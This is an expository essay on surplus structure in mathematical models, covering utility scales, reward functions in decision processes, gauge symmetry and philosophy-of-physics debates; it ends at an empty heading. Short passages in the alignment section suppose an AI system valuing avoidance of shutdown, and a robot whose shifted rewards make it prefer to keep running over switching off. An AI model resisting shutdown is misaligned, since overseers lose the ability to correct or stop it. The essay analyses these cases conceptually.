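# Surplus structure in mathematical models of agency and goals

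## What does it mean for a model of an agent to have surplus structure?

Surplus structure is mathematical structure in a model that corresponds to nothing the modeller means to represent. Michael Redhead (1975) introduced the term for physical theories in *Symmetry in Intertheory Relations*, but it also applies to models of agents. An agent here is anything a modeller describes as choosing among options in pursuit of a goal, such as a shopper, a firm, a chess program or an AI system that books flights. Economists and AI researchers describe agents with numbers for how likely events are and how good outcomes are. Some features of those numbers reflect the agent, but others reflect only how the modeller chose to write them down. These others are called representational artifacts, and they are easy to mistake for facts about the agent, though they change or disappear when an equally good description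 replaces the original.

### Scales of temperature and scales of utility

Suppose three days have temperatures of 10, 20 and 40 degrees Celsius, or 50, 68 and 104 degrees Fahrenheit. The hottest day is twice as hot as the middle one in Celsius, but about 1.53 times as hot in Fahrenheit. The weather is the same, so "twice as hot" is an artifact of where the Celsius scale puts its zero. Ratios of temperature differences, however, are the same on both scales. The step from 20 to 40 degrees Celsius is twice the step from 10 to 20, and the corresponding Fahrenheit steps are 36 and 18 degrees. This is because the conversion rule is F = 1.8C + 32, so the 32 cancels when one temperature is subtracted from another, and the 1.8 cancels when one difference is divided by another.

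The psychologist S. S. Stevens (1946) turned this into a general test in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, which sorts scales by the changes of numbering they allow. A nominal scale, such as the numbers on football shirts, allows any one-to-one relabelling. An ordinal scale, such as the hardness of minerals, allows any change that keeps the order. An interval scale allows x' = ax + b with a positive, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, and a ratio scale, such as length, allows only multiplication by a positive constant. On this approach, a statement about the measured thing is meaningful if its truth value stays the same under every change the scale allows.

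The type of scale can't be chosen at will, because assuming that a type suits a variable is an empirical assumption about that variable (Narens, 1981). For example, physicists found an absolute zero of temperature, and Stevens thought that temperature measured from there probably forms a ratio scale. On that scale, the 40°C day is about 7 per cent hotter than the 20°C day, a comparison that can't be made by taking the ratio of the readings on either household thermometer.

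Utility functions, like the Celsius scale, have an arbitrary zero and unit. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome so that the agent prefers whichever option has the higher expected value, which is the average of the numbers for its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose an agent has utilities of 0 for an evening at home, 4 for a film and 10 for a concert. The rule u' = 2u + 3 changes these to 3, 11 and 23, but the agent would still make the same choices, both between sure things and between gambles.

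This is no accident of the example. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives the modern form of a theorem by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. It concerns preferences over lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes, and it has four conditions:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: the preferences contain no cycles.
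- Continuity: small changes in probability cause no abrupt reversals.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, leaves the preference between them as it was.

If an agent's preferences meet all four conditions, there is a utility function u whose expected value ranks lotteries exactly as the agent does. This function is unique up to a positive affine transformation, which replaces u with au + b, where a > 0. This kind of result is called a representation theorem, a proof that preferences meeting certain conditions can be described by numbers of a certain kind, usually with a statement of how unique those numbers are.

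The example illustrates the uniqueness half. Suppose the agent can choose between the film for certain and a gamble that yields the concert with probability p and an evening at home otherwise. The agent is indifferent at p = 0.4, because 0.4 × 10 = 4. That probability is a fact about the agent's preferences, and any utility function for this agent has to put the film four tenths of the way from home to concert. The modeller can choose only two numbers, one for the worst outcome and a larger one for the best. Indifference probabilities then fix the rest.

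| Statement about the agent | With u (0, 4, 10) | With u' (3, 11, 23) | Same in both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It prefers the concert to the film | 10 > 4 | 23 > 11 | Yes |
| It is indifferent between the film and a gamble on the concert, with home as the alternative, at probability p | p = 0.4 | p = 0.4 | Yes |
| The step from film to concert is k times the step from home to film | k = 1.5 | k = 1.5 | Yes |
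| The concert is worth k times as much as the film | k = 2.5 | k ≈ 2.1 | No |
| The concert beats the film by d units | d = 6 | d = 12 | No |
| An evening at home is worth nothing | 0 | 3 | No |

The sign of a utility is also an artifact. Subtracting 5 from every number in u changes the film's utility from 4 to −1, but the agent likes the film no less. The claim that the agent thinks the film is worse than what it has now is not an artifact, because it compares two outcomes.

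Both the order of the outcomes' utilities and the spacing between them matter, because the spacing determines which risks are worth taking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives an example. A walker thinks rain is 60 per cent likely and must decide whether to carry an umbrella. Being dry but encumbered has utility 5, being wet 0, and being dry and free 10. Taking the umbrella has expected utility 5 and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, their order is the same, but taking the umbrella has expected utility 4 and leaving it has 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker should leave it.

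It is less clear that spacing measures how strongly the agent wants things. The theorem uses only preferences among lotteries, so a ratio of 1.5 between two steps reflects both how much the agent likes the outcomes and its attitude to risk. The ratio also depends on the convention that a lottery's value is the average of its outcomes' values, weighted by probability. Ranking lotteries by the cube of their expected utility would reproduce the same preferences, but the three evenings would have values of 0, 64 and 1,000, and the ratio would be about 14.6. The indifference probability would still be 0.4. Comparisons between people have even less support. Alice's and Bob's utilities are each based on their own preferences, and as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, no preferences span the two of them, so a 10 for Alice need not match a 10 for Bob.

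### Redhead's definition and two kinds of surplus

A model is a mathematical object used to represent something. Its intended interpretation specifies which parts of the model represent which parts of the world. A symmetry is a transformation of the model that leaves a stated set of its features unchanged. Redhead treats symmetry as a pair, a set of transformations and the set of features they preserve, so a claim of symmetry is incomplete unless it specifies both. *Gauge Symmetries, Symmetry Breaking, and Gauge-Invariant Approaches* (Berghofer, François and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a snowflake, which looks the same after a turn of sixty degrees but not after a turn of fifty. Cubing the utilities of the outcomes is a symmetry if the only feature to be preserved is the ranking of outcomes that are certain, but not if preferences among gambles must also be preserved.

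Two descriptions are equivalent when they agree on everything that has a meaning under the intended interpretation. An invariant is a quantity or relation that is the same in all equivalent descriptions, as the 0.4 is. We therefore need an interpretation before we can decide which descriptions are equivalent. Someone who believed that agents have a true zero of satisfaction, as temperature has an absolute zero, would not accept u and 2u + 3 as equivalent. The theorem shows only that preferences among lotteries do not determine such a zero, so it cannot refute that belief.

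In Redhead's own definition, a physical theory T matches a mathematical structure M exactly, element for element and relation for relation, and M is part of a larger structure M'. Physicists often calculate in M', and the surplus is whatever M' contains beyond M. Berghofer and colleagues mention the use of complex numbers in analysing electrical circuits. An engineer may write an alternating voltage as a complex number because the algebra is shorter, and then discard the imaginary part, which is surplus because the voltage itself is a real quantity.

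Redhead thought the line between T and the rest can move, because some terms begin as uninterpreted symbols and acquire a referent later. His example is the molecule, which positivists such as Ernst Mach regarded as a calculating device until Einstein and Smoluchowski gave a quantitative explanation of Brownian motion, the jitter of particles in a fluid.

Later writers have used "surplus structure" more widely. Samuel Fletcher cites Redhead's paper for the idea that structure is surplus if it varies under a theory's symmetries. Berghofer and colleagues report that surplus is widely understood as having many mathematical representations of one physical state, which they find too broad because it would count every use of coordinates. The narrower and wider usages refer to different things, and models of agents contain both.

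The zero point of a utility function represents nothing about the agent. The functions u and 2u + 3 are different mathematical objects, but nothing about the agent distinguishes them. Pitts (2018), in *Empirical Equivalence, Artificial Gauge Freedom and a Generalized Kretschmann Objection*, recalls an example by the philosopher Clark Glymour that shows how easy it is to create such distinctions. Glymour replaces "force" in a theory with the sum of two quantities, "gorce" and "morce", where only the sum has any effect. Any amount can then be moved from gorce to morce without consequence. Physicists encounter serious cases in gauge theories, which philosophers generally agree raise distinctive puzzles about mathematical representation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gauge Theories in Physics* (2025).

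Other surplus consists of elements that the intended interpretation rules out. Some decision theories rank acts that nobody could perform, such as one that leaves the walker soaked by rain on a dry day. These impossible acts fit Redhead's definition because they are the part of M' that lies outside M, and a modeller can try to delete them. Deletion does not work for the zero of utility, because every utility function has its zero somewhere, so no particular element of the model is surplus. The remedy is a quotient, a new model in which each element is a whole set of equivalent descriptions, so that u and 2u + 3 belong to the same element.

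### A small decision process

Much of the theory of AI agents uses a model in which choices follow one another. A Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action, and a reward function, which assigns a number to each step. A policy is a rule, possibly a random one, for choosing actions. The return is the sum of the rewards over a run, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

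return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The modeller treats the agent as maximising the expected value of this sum.

A robot starts in the corridor of a building that also has a kitchen and a cellar. At each step in the corridor, it can stay for a reward of 1 or move to the kitchen for a reward of 0. Once in the kitchen, it remains there and receives 3 per step. No door leads to the cellar, but the reward function covers every state and assigns 1,000 to each step there. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, staying in the corridor forever returns 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 and moving to the kitchen returns 0.9 × 3/(1 − 0.9) = 27, so the best policy is to move. With γ = 0.2, the returns are 1.25 and 0.75, so the best policy is to stay. Changing the discount factor can therefore change the best policy.

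If we double every reward and add 3, the returns at γ = 0.9 become 50 and 84, which are 2 × 10 + 30 and 2 × 27 + 30, and the robot still moves to the kitchen. The symmetry of utility functions carries over to rewards here only because every run goes on forever. Suppose instead that the robot has an off switch that ends the run, and that every step gives a reward of −1, including the step on which it switches off. Switching off at once returns −1 and running forever returns −10, so the robot prefers to stop. Adding 3 to each reward changes these returns to 2 and 20, so it now prefers to continue. The preference reverses because a positive constant added to each step raises the value of longer runs more, whereas a constant added to the value of every whole run would leave the robot's preferences unchanged.

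The cellar is surplus of the impossible kind. Changing its reward from 1,000 to −1,000 doesn't affect any policy's return from the corridor, so the number is also a distinction without a difference. The two kinds of surplus can therefore overlap, though here a modeller can simply delete the cellar. Whether to do so depends on the interpretation. The 1,000 means nothing if the model describes the building as it stands, but it may be the most important number in the model if the model describes a robot that will still be at work after the builders have cut a new door.

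### Why the notation matters for AI alignment

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims that people intend. Levine observes that the same drone can deliver a pizza or a bomb depending on its goal, so researchers want to state and measure a system's goals. Suppose an evaluator reports that a system assigns negative utility to being switched off. The minus sign alone reflects only where the evaluator chose to put zero on the utility scale. A claim about the system itself, which could be true or false, would be that it would accept a 40 per cent risk of failing its task to avoid being switched off. Even this kind of claim may go beyond the evidence because, as Levine notes, the same behaviour is consistent with many pairings of beliefs and goals.

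A model's intended interpretation also needs care. Developers train many AI agents by reinforcement learning, which scores an agent's actions with a reward function. This function represents the scoring rule used in training, but it may not represent what the trained agent wants. Levine warns that trained agents often do not adopt the reward as their own goal, especially in environments unlike those they were trained in.

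In active inference, a theory from neuroscience, the modeller writes the goal as a probability distribution g over the observations that the agent would like to receive, instead of as a utility function. Levine translates between the two by setting the utility of an observation equal to log g. If the three evenings are the observations, utilities of 0, 4 and 10 correspond to goal probabilities of about 0.00005, 0.0025 and 0.9975, whose logarithms are −10.003, −6.003 and −0.003. Because probabilities must sum to one, the zero of the utility scale is now fixed, and every evening has a negative utility, including the one the agent likes best.

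The unit of utility is surplus structure in expected utility theory but not in active inference. For an agent that only maximises expected utility, u and 2u describe the same preferences. An agent in active inference also values information, and the theory adds this value to the goal term when it scores a policy. Doubling the utilities therefore doubles the weight of the goal relative to information, which can change which policy scores best. The agent with doubled utilities is less willing to give up a good outcome in order to learn something.

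## How do philosophers of physics decide which structure is surplus?

Philosophers of physics usually use symmetries to look for surplus structure. If a transformation changes the value of some quantity and the theory's laws still hold, they take this as a reason to doubt that the quantity is real. This reasoning works well for absolute velocity and the electromagnetic potential. It fails if every transformation that preserves the laws counts as a symmetry, and much of the recent debate is about what else a symmetry has to preserve.

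### Absolute velocity

Isaac Newton believed that the points of space persist through time. Every body would then have an absolute velocity, its velocity through space itself, as well as velocities relative to other bodies. Dasgupta (2016), in *Symmetry as an Epistemic Notion (Twice Over)*, considers a world of point particles that obey two laws: force equals mass times acceleration, and gravity weakens with the square of the distance. Suppose we give every particle an extra velocity w of 5 miles per hour to the north, throughout its history. This transformation is a uniform boost, and its effects are easy to check:

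- A particle that was at position x(t) at time t is now at x(t) + wt.
- Its absolute velocity changes from v to v + w.
- Its acceleration stays the same, because w is constant.
- Its distance from any other particle stays the same, because wt cancels when we subtract one position from the other. The gravitational forces therefore stay the same too.

Since forces, masses and accelerations are as before, the boosted particles also obey the laws.

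No instrument could detect whether a body is at absolute rest or moving uniformly. Suppose a device is meant to display "at rest" if a body is at rest at noon, and "moving" otherwise. In a boosted copy of the world, where everything has the same extra constant velocity, a body that was at rest at noon is moving. But the particles in the display have the same positions relative to one another, so it still reads "at rest". The laws also hold in the boosted world, so the device would behave this way there, and it fails as a detector. This argument applies to every possible device, so it shows more than the experience of sitting in a smoothly moving train.

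Dasgupta's version of the inference can be written as follows:

1. The laws L are the complete laws of motion of our world.
2. Feature X varies under the symmetries of L.
3. Therefore X is undetectable.
4. Other things being equal, we should prefer theories without undetectable structure.
5. Therefore, other things being equal, we should conclude that X is not real.

"Undetectable" here means that X could not affect our senses in any physically possible way. Electrons are detectable in this sense, because they can move the needle of an instrument. Dasgupta makes detection an intermediate step in the argument because he doubts that absolute velocity plays no role in Newton's theory, where a particle's absolute velocity now helps to determine its absolute velocity later.

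Newton's belief in absolute rest was reasonable because other things were not equal. He knew that his laws held equally well after a boost, but he also knew that water in a spinning bucket climbs the sides, which seemed to require absolute acceleration. The only rival view he knew, that all motion is relative to other bodies, could not account for the bucket. Galilean spacetime, which was developed later, solves the problem by distinguishing straight, unaccelerated paths through spacetime from curved ones without singling out any straight path as being at rest. It therefore defines absolute acceleration without defining absolute velocity.

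### The electromagnetic potential

Physicists combine the electric and magnetic fields into one object, F, and often calculate it from another, the potential A. In components, F_μν = ∂_μA_ν − ∂_νA_μ, where ∂_μ is the rate of change in direction μ. The short form is F = dA. Now take any smooth function χ of space and time, and add its rates of change, dχ, to the potential. The new field is

F' = d(A + dχ) = dA + d(dχ) = F.

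The extra term is zero because its components are ∂_μ∂_νχ − ∂_ν∂_μχ, and taking the two derivatives in either order gives the same result.

For example, a uniform magnetic field of strength B pointing along the z axis has a potential with spatial components (0, Bx, 0). The strength of the field is the rate of change of the second component along x minus the rate of change of the first along y, which is B − 0 = B. If we choose χ = −Bxy, then dχ is (−By, −Bx, 0), and adding it gives the new potential (−By, 0, 0). The field is still 0 − (−B) = B. The old potential points along the y axis and is zero wherever x = 0, while the new one points along the x axis and is zero wherever y = 0, so the potential's direction and the places where it is zero are artifacts.

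A boost adds the same velocity everywhere, but χ can vary across space and time, which gives a second reason to doubt that the potential is real. Let χ be zero everywhere before noon but not afterwards. Then A and A + dχ agree until noon and differ later, though both satisfy the equations. If the potential were real, its entire past would not determine its future. In interpreting such theories, Berghofer and colleagues aim to avoid this kind of indeterminism, commitment to quantities that nobody could measure, and mathematics that matches nothing real. They also cite the physicist Eugene Wigner, who compared this symmetry to one we could create by adding a ghost's location to our equations and requiring them to hold wherever the ghost was.

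As Møller-Nielsen (2016) argues in *Invariance, Interpretation, and Motivation*, the natural reading of the classical theory is that F represents the electromagnetic field and A is a convenient way of calculating it. Quantum effects complicate this reading.

### Belot's challenge

These successes suggest a general recipe in which we find a theory's symmetries and then treat any two solutions they connect as descriptions of the same situation. *Symmetry and Equivalence* (Belot 2013) shows what happens if we take this recipe literally. The recipe rests on two doctrines. The first is that a theory's symmetries are the transformations that turn solutions of its equations into solutions. The second is that two solutions are physically equivalent, meaning equally suited to representing any given situation, if and only if a symmetry connects them.

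Newton's equations have one solution in which a planet circles a star and another in which a comet flies past the star and never returns. We can define a transformation that swaps these two solutions and leaves all the others alone. It turns every solution into a solution, so it is a symmetry by the first doctrine, and by the second doctrine the two solutions are physically equivalent. The same argument works for any two solutions, so all solutions of the theory are equivalent, and nobody could use the theory to tell one system from another. Requiring transformations to be smooth barely helps, because a smooth rearrangement of the solutions can still carry almost any one of them to any other.

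Belot finds similar trouble with the symmetries that mathematicians and physicists actually use, not just with the contrived swap. A weight on a spring obeys the equation q'' = −q in suitable units, where q is its distance from the resting point and q'' its acceleration. The solutions are q = a cos t + b sin t. Adding cos t to any solution gives another solution, so this counts as a symmetry, but it turns q = 0, a weight that never moves, into a weight that swings forever. Belot's other examples include a planet orbiting a fixed star, where symmetries that preserve energy turn circular orbits into long, thin ones. Some definitions also leave out transformations that we want to include. For instance, if a symmetry has to preserve energy, boosts do not count as symmetries because they change kinetic energy.

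| Kind of symmetry | What it preserves | Different situations that come out equivalent | Equivalent situations that come out different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any map between solutions | Which histories are solutions | Any two solutions | None |
| Classical | The equation of motion, under a smooth change of its variables | A still weight and a swinging one | None among Belot's examples |
| Variational | Also the Lagrangian, a function from which physicists derive the equation | A still weight and a swinging one | A system and its boosted copy |
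| Hamiltonian | The energy and the geometry of the space of states | Circular and elongated orbits of equal energy | A system and its boosted copy |

A particle with no forces on it obeys q'' = 0, and q = wt is one of the solutions. Adding wt to any other solution is a boost, and Belot thinks we are right to treat the original and boosted solutions as equivalent. Formally, this is the same operation we applied to the weight on the spring, adding one solution to another. We accept the equivalence for the particle but not for the spring because we already think that a swinging weight differs from a still one, whereas uniform motion through empty space does not differ from rest in any way that matters. That judgement does not come from the equations. Redhead points out that a symmetry is always a symmetry with respect to certain features, so someone has to choose those features before the search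 for symmetries can reveal any surplus.

### What a symmetry has to preserve

An obvious candidate for what symmetries must preserve is whatever we can observe. Ismael and van Fraassen, in *Symmetry as a guide to superfluous theoretical structure*, divide quantities into three groups. Qualitative quantities are ones we can perceive directly, even if only by roughly telling apart colours, textures or smells. Others are measurable but not qualitative, such as mass, which an astronomer can calculate from the motions of bodies by assuming Newton's laws. The rest are unmeasurable, and superfluous structure is found among them. Ismael and van Fraassen require the symmetries that reveal it to preserve the qualitative features of every model as well as the laws. This requirement excludes the swap of planet and comet and the change from a still weight to a swinging one, but allows boosts.

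Dasgupta agrees that symmetries must preserve appearances, but sees a danger of circularity. If we need a list of the physical quantities that we observe before we can find the symmetries, where does the list come from? A physicist 150 years ago would have put spatial distance on it. Physicists removed it, Dasgupta argues, because of the symmetries of special relativity, so they needed the symmetries in order to draw up the list. (Fletcher (2018), in *On Surplus Structure Arguments*, thinks this example is flawed, because an object's proper length does not vary under those symmetries.)

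Dasgupta's remedy is to define observational equivalence without naming any physical quantity. One option is to use reports such as "the trolley travelled two metres", which an experimenter can accept as correct without deciding whether space is as Newton or Einstein described it. A symmetry must then preserve both the laws and the correctness of all such reports. On this view, finding symmetries is not a purely mathematical task. Even if doubling every mass, with a compensating change in the strength of gravity, preserved Newton's laws, we would still need to know whether the world would look the same to people whose brains had also doubled in mass. Nobody has experienced such a change, and Dasgupta suggests that the answer may have to come from the philosophy of mind.

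Fletcher doubts that observation can come first in this way. Suppose someone reports that "my only firecracker went off at event p", where p is a particular point of spacetime. If such reports count as observations, no transformation that moves the explosion to another point can be a symmetry, because it would make the report incorrect. Excluding the report because nobody observes the identity of a spacetime point already assumes a view about what the theory represents. Fletcher proposes that we adjust our views about observation, symmetry and interpretation together, as new arguments and experiments come in. Before 1956, for example, physicists commonly supposed that no experiment could reveal an absolute difference between left and right. C. S. Wu and her colleagues then found one in the radioactive decay of cobalt-60, which showed that the supposed symmetry fails and that the distinction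 between left and right is real.

Fletcher also replaces Belot's second doctrine with two weaker conditions on what models can represent. The first is that if two models can represent exactly the same situations, some transformation that preserves the laws and everything observable must connect them. The second is that isomorphic models can represent exactly the same situations. Isomorphic models are alike in every respect that matters for the kind of mathematical object they are, as two vector spaces of the same dimension are. If a transformation preserving the laws and everything observable connects two models that are not isomorphic, the conditions do not settle whether the models can represent the same situations, and that depends on further argument. Belot's challenge was to find a purely formal kind of symmetry that guarantees equivalence, and these conditions do not meet it. Fletcher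 and Dasgupta both think it was a mistake to demand a purely formal answer.

### Declaring models equivalent

A boosted copy of Newton's universe is one of the cases in between. No observation distinguishes it from the original, but the two models are not isomorphic in Newton's spacetime, which contains a standard of rest. On what Møller-Nielsen calls the interpretational view, which he reports is the orthodox one, we may simply declare that the two models represent the same situation. He defends a motivational view, on which a symmetry gives us a reason to look for an account of what the models have in common, and we may treat them as equivalent only once we have found it.

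On the motivational view, not every symmetry calls for new mathematics. Suppose we move all matter three metres to the left, at all times. Newton's space is the same everywhere, so the shifted model is isomorphic to the original and differs only in which points of space lie under which bodies. If a point has no identity beyond its place in a pattern of distances, the two models describe the same situation. Gomes (2025), in *Representational schemes for theories with symmetry*, makes the same distinction between the shift, which leaves the background structure of space and time unchanged, and a boost, which changes how matter moves relative to Newton's standard of rest. Potentials that differ by dχ are not isomorphic either, when we read them as ordinary fields on spacetime, so Møller-Nielsen thinks that they also call for a reformulation. The formulation in terms of F provides one.

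The motivational view is more convincing in Newton's case. If he had called absolute velocity unreal but kept his spacetime, he would have needed to explain absolute acceleration, which he defined as change in absolute velocity. Galilean spacetime provides the explanation, because acceleration there is departure from a straight path.

Even isomorphic models sometimes represent different things in practice. For example, general relativists often study an isolated object in a spacetime that becomes flat far away. Gomes notes that they treat certain transformations that do not die away at great distances as leading to a different physical possibility. Luc's *Arguments from scientific practice in the debate about the physical equivalence* examines arguments that two models represent distinct situations because scientists treat them as distinct. Whether they do depends largely on whether the models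 cover the whole universe or only part of it. A ship in smooth motion and a ship at anchor look the same from inside a closed cabin, but differ in their relation to the shore. Fletcher's condition can accommodate such cases, because two models may be equally suited to every task while a physicist uses them for different ones, as a chess player does with two identical pawns.

### Reduction and sophistication

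Once we decide that some structure is surplus, we can remove it or leave it in the theory. The philosopher Neil Dewar calls these options reduction and sophistication, and *Symmetries as Isomorphisms* (Chen 2024) compares them. A reduced theory uses only invariant quantities. In electromagnetism, it would use the field tensor F, and for the boosted particles, Chen suggests replacing velocities with accelerations. A sophisticated theory has models that still vary under the symmetry, but it counts them as isomorphic, so the variation has no more physical significance than the choice of which points the bodies occupy.

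Dewar describes two ways to achieve this. In internal sophistication, the modeller rebuilds the models out of objects for which the symmetry is an isomorphism. For electromagnetism, the modeller attaches a circle to every point of spacetime, and the potential becomes a rule for carrying a position on one circle to the circles nearby. Adding dχ then amounts to rotating each circle by its own angle, which leaves the structure unchanged because no position on a circle is special. In external sophistication, the modeller keeps the old models and stipulates that the symmetries are isomorphisms. For example, the modeller can start with the plane, with its lengths and angles, and declare that every invertible linear map is an isomorphism. Some of these maps stretch and shear the plane, so lengths and angles no longer count as structure and only a vector space remains.

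Keeping the potential helps with explanation. The field obeys the rule F_μν = −F_νμ, which the reduced theory has to assume. If F comes from a potential, the rule follows because swapping the subscripts in ∂_μA_ν − ∂_νA_μ reverses its sign. One of the two equations that govern F also becomes automatic. Dewar adds that an adequate reduced theory may not always exist. There are stronger arguments that gauge structure is indispensable, but the potential has these benefits even in the classical theory.

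The main objection to external sophistication comes from Martens and Read, who, as Chen reports, find the stipulation opaque because it requires us to ignore the differences between the models without explaining what the world is like once we do. This is close to Møller-Nielsen's complaint about the interpretational view. We know what remains in the example of the plane, but Chen points out that a well-defined structure is not guaranteed in general. She makes the stipulation rigorous using category theory, which describes mathematical objects through the maps between them, but she accepts that her method does not reveal the internal structure of ordinary models of spacetime. Internal sophistication avoids the objection, but it may not always be available.

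There are practical considerations too. It can be very hard to tell whether two complicated models are isomorphic, and according to Gomes, this is why working physicists often look for invariant quantities they can compare directly. Fletcher recommends adding isomorphisms when a symmetry may turn out to be only approximate, because adding them is easier to undo than removing the structure.

### The same test for agents

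Belot's swap has a counterpart for agents. Suppose one agent prefers a concert to a film and a film to an evening at home, while another has the reverse preferences, and both satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions for rationality. A transformation that swaps these two agents and leaves all others unchanged turns every rational agent into a rational agent. If preserving rationality were enough for a symmetry, and symmetries implied equivalence, all rational agents would have the same goals. We reject this conclusion because we use utility functions to represent an agent's preferences, so a symmetry must preserve those preferences too.

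Given that purpose, u and 2u + 3 are equivalent even by Møller-Nielsen's stricter standard, because the representation theorem shows that both represent the same pattern of preferences among lotteries. A reductionist could discard the numbers and work with the preferences directly. A sophisticated modeller could keep the numbers and count every change of zero and unit as an isomorphism, as we already do with the Celsius scale.

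A formal symmetry alone cannot show that structure in a model of an agent is surplus, because that also depends on what the model is for. With a discount factor of 0.9, the robot in the corridor did best to move to the kitchen, where the reward was 3 per step. It would also do best to move if the kitchen's reward were 4, so a modeller who only wants to predict its route through the building as it stands can treat 3 and 4 as equivalent. The difference matters to a modeller who plans to raise the corridor's reward from 1 to 3, because staying would then return 30, which is more than the robot would get by moving if the kitchen's reward were 3 (27) but less than if it were 4 (36).

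## Is having many equivalent descriptions the same as having too much structure?

Having many equivalent descriptions is not the same as having too much structure. A model can have many equivalent descriptions because it contains distinctions that match nothing in the world, such as where a utility function places its zero. It can also have them because it has so little structure that different parts could play the same role, as any blank counter can stand for any player in a board game. Removing structure eliminates the first kind of equivalence but tends to increase the second. Philosophers of physics worked out the difference in an exchange about electromagnetism that began with Weatherall's *Understanding Gauge* (2015).

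### Models and arrows

Both sides of the exchange use category theory to describe a theory by its models and the arrows between them. An arrow matches one model with another in a way that preserves everything that counts as significant in the theory. Two models can have no arrow between them, one arrow or many. Every model has an identity arrow, which matches each of its parts with itself. Any other arrow from a model to itself is a non-trivial symmetry.

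Bradley and Weatherall (2025), in *We Have Never Been Sophisticated*, discuss an example of Dewar's. In one theory, every glove is either left-handed or right-handed. In a second theory, the only facts are which gloves match. Suppose one world has two left gloves and one right glove, and another has one left and two right. Arrows in the first theory have to pair left gloves with left gloves, so no arrow connects these worlds. In the second theory, each world has a matching pair and an odd glove, so an arrow connects them.

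We can translate the first theory into the second by dropping the labels "left" and "right". This translation is a functor, meaning that it takes models to models and arrows to arrows. A functor is full if every arrow between two translated models comes from an arrow between the originals. This one is not full, because the arrow between the two worlds appears only after translation. Mathematicians say that such a functor forgets structure, in this case handedness.

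Suppose a third theory records only the pattern, "a pair and an odd one", and has no arrows except identities. In the second theory, swapping the two matching gloves is a symmetry. Translation into the third theory sends both the swap and the identity arrow to the same identity arrow. A functor is faithful if it never merges two arrows between the same models in this way. A functor that does merge them is said to forget "stuff", which here is the individual gloves, since the third theory does not record them.

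### The dispute about the potential

The potentials A and A + dχ give the same electromagnetic field F. Weatherall first considers a theory whose models are potentials and whose arrows must preserve the potential. Although the fields of A and A + dχ are identical, no arrow of this theory matches the two potentials point by point, so the translation from potentials to fields is not full. It forgets only structure. Weatherall thinks this is what people mean when they say that electromagnetism has excess structure. His rule of thumb is to look for models that are not isomorphic but that we interpret as having the same content.

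Nguyen, Teh and Wells (2017), in *Why surplus structure is not superfluous*, reply that physicists who call the potential redundant already treat A and A + dχ as equivalent, so the redundancy they mean must remain after we add the missing arrows. Suppose we add one arrow for each gauge transformation. If χ is constant, then dχ = 0 and the arrow leads from A back to A. Every potential now has many symmetries, and translation into fields turns them all into the identity. The translation therefore forgets stuff, which Nguyen and colleagues call surplus* structure. They add that these constant transformations are useful, because charge conservation follows from them once the theory includes charged matter. They also argue that a gauge theory needs this stuff to build fields out of local pieces.

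Their paper prompted Weatherall to recheck one of his own proofs. He had claimed that translating the version of electromagnetism with a circle attached to each point of spacetime into fields forgets nothing. He found that the translation forgets stuff, and he published a correction. His main claim still holds, because the translation is full and so does not forget structure.

Bradley and Weatherall (2019), in *On Representational Redundancy, Surplus Structure, and the Hole Argument*, argue that the version with extra arrows has less structure. Allowing at most one arrow between any two potentials makes the theory equivalent to the theory of fields. A functor from this version to the one with all the arrows misses the extra symmetries, so it is not full and therefore forgets structure. Nguyen and colleagues' criterion and Weatherall's thus give opposite answers about which version has surplus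 structure.

The potential only relates positions on neighbouring circles, so turning every circle by the same angle doesn't change it. To remove that symmetry, we would have to mark a reference position on every circle, which would add structure.

Both sides prefer the version with all the arrows, so the dispute is partly about words. It still matters for method, because a physicist who wanted to minimise stuff would mark the circles, while one who wanted to minimise structure would leave them blank.

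### Three senses of redundancy

Bradley and Weatherall distinguish three meanings of "representational redundancy". In the first, a single mathematical object can represent the same situation in several equally good ways. Suppose we represent compass directions at a place on Earth with a two-dimensional vector space, which has no lengths or angles. Any vector except zero can represent North, and any vector that does not lie along the same line can then represent East. Once we have chosen both, the relations between compass directions determine which vectors represent the others.

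If the space comes with lengths and angles, we have fewer choices. North must be a vector of length one, and East must be one of the two such vectors at right angles to it. If the space comes with two vectors already labelled North and East, we have no choice left. The set of symmetries shrinks too, from all invertible linear maps, to rotations and reflections, to the identity alone. A symmetry has to preserve all the structure of the space, so adding structure can remove symmetries but cannot create any.

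The second sense concerns distinct but isomorphic copies. If two people choose different vectors for North and East, they get two different marked spaces, and exactly one arrow takes the first to the second. This kind of redundancy occurs throughout modern mathematics, because we can always replace the elements of a model with others and keep the relations between them, so we can't infer from it how much structure a theory has.

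In the third sense, models that are not isomorphic represent the same situation equally well. Suppose we model a gas as a collection of billiard balls and then paint the balls, although gas particles have no colour. A model with red balls and one with blue balls differ by the theory's own standards, but both represent the gas equally well. This is Weatherall's excess structure, and we can remove it by leaving out the paint. Bradley and Weatherall credit the example to the philosopher James Ladyman.

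Confusing the first sense with the third causes trouble in general relativity. Its models include an empty, flat spacetime that looks the same after a shift in any direction, so the theory has redundancy in the first sense. We could remove that redundancy by giving each point of spacetime a permanent label. But many philosophers who think general relativity has surplus structure object to the idea that points have identities of their own, and the labels would add those identities to the theory.

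The trade-off has limits. Comparing symmetries works best when two objects are built on the same underlying set, as Bradley notes in *Excess Structure in the Constrained Hamiltonian Formalism*. A single translation can also forget both structure and stuff. *Between a Stone and a Hausdorff Space* (2023) gives the example of spacetimes containing pairs of points that no disjoint neighbourhoods separate. Translating these spacetimes into an algebraic theory loses both distinctions between models and the symmetry that swaps the points in each pair.

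Redundancy of the first sort can also cause problems. In some theories, the equations determine a unique future from a given starting state only if we count certain histories as the same. Gryb and Thébault (2026) argue in *Nomic Structure and Reduction* that we must then identify these histories. By contrast, moving every particle in a solution of Newton's equations three metres to the left gives another solution, and we need a physical reason to identify it with the original. Bradley likewise accepts that there can be good reason to remove this redundancy, but denies that doing so removes excess structure.

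### Utility functions

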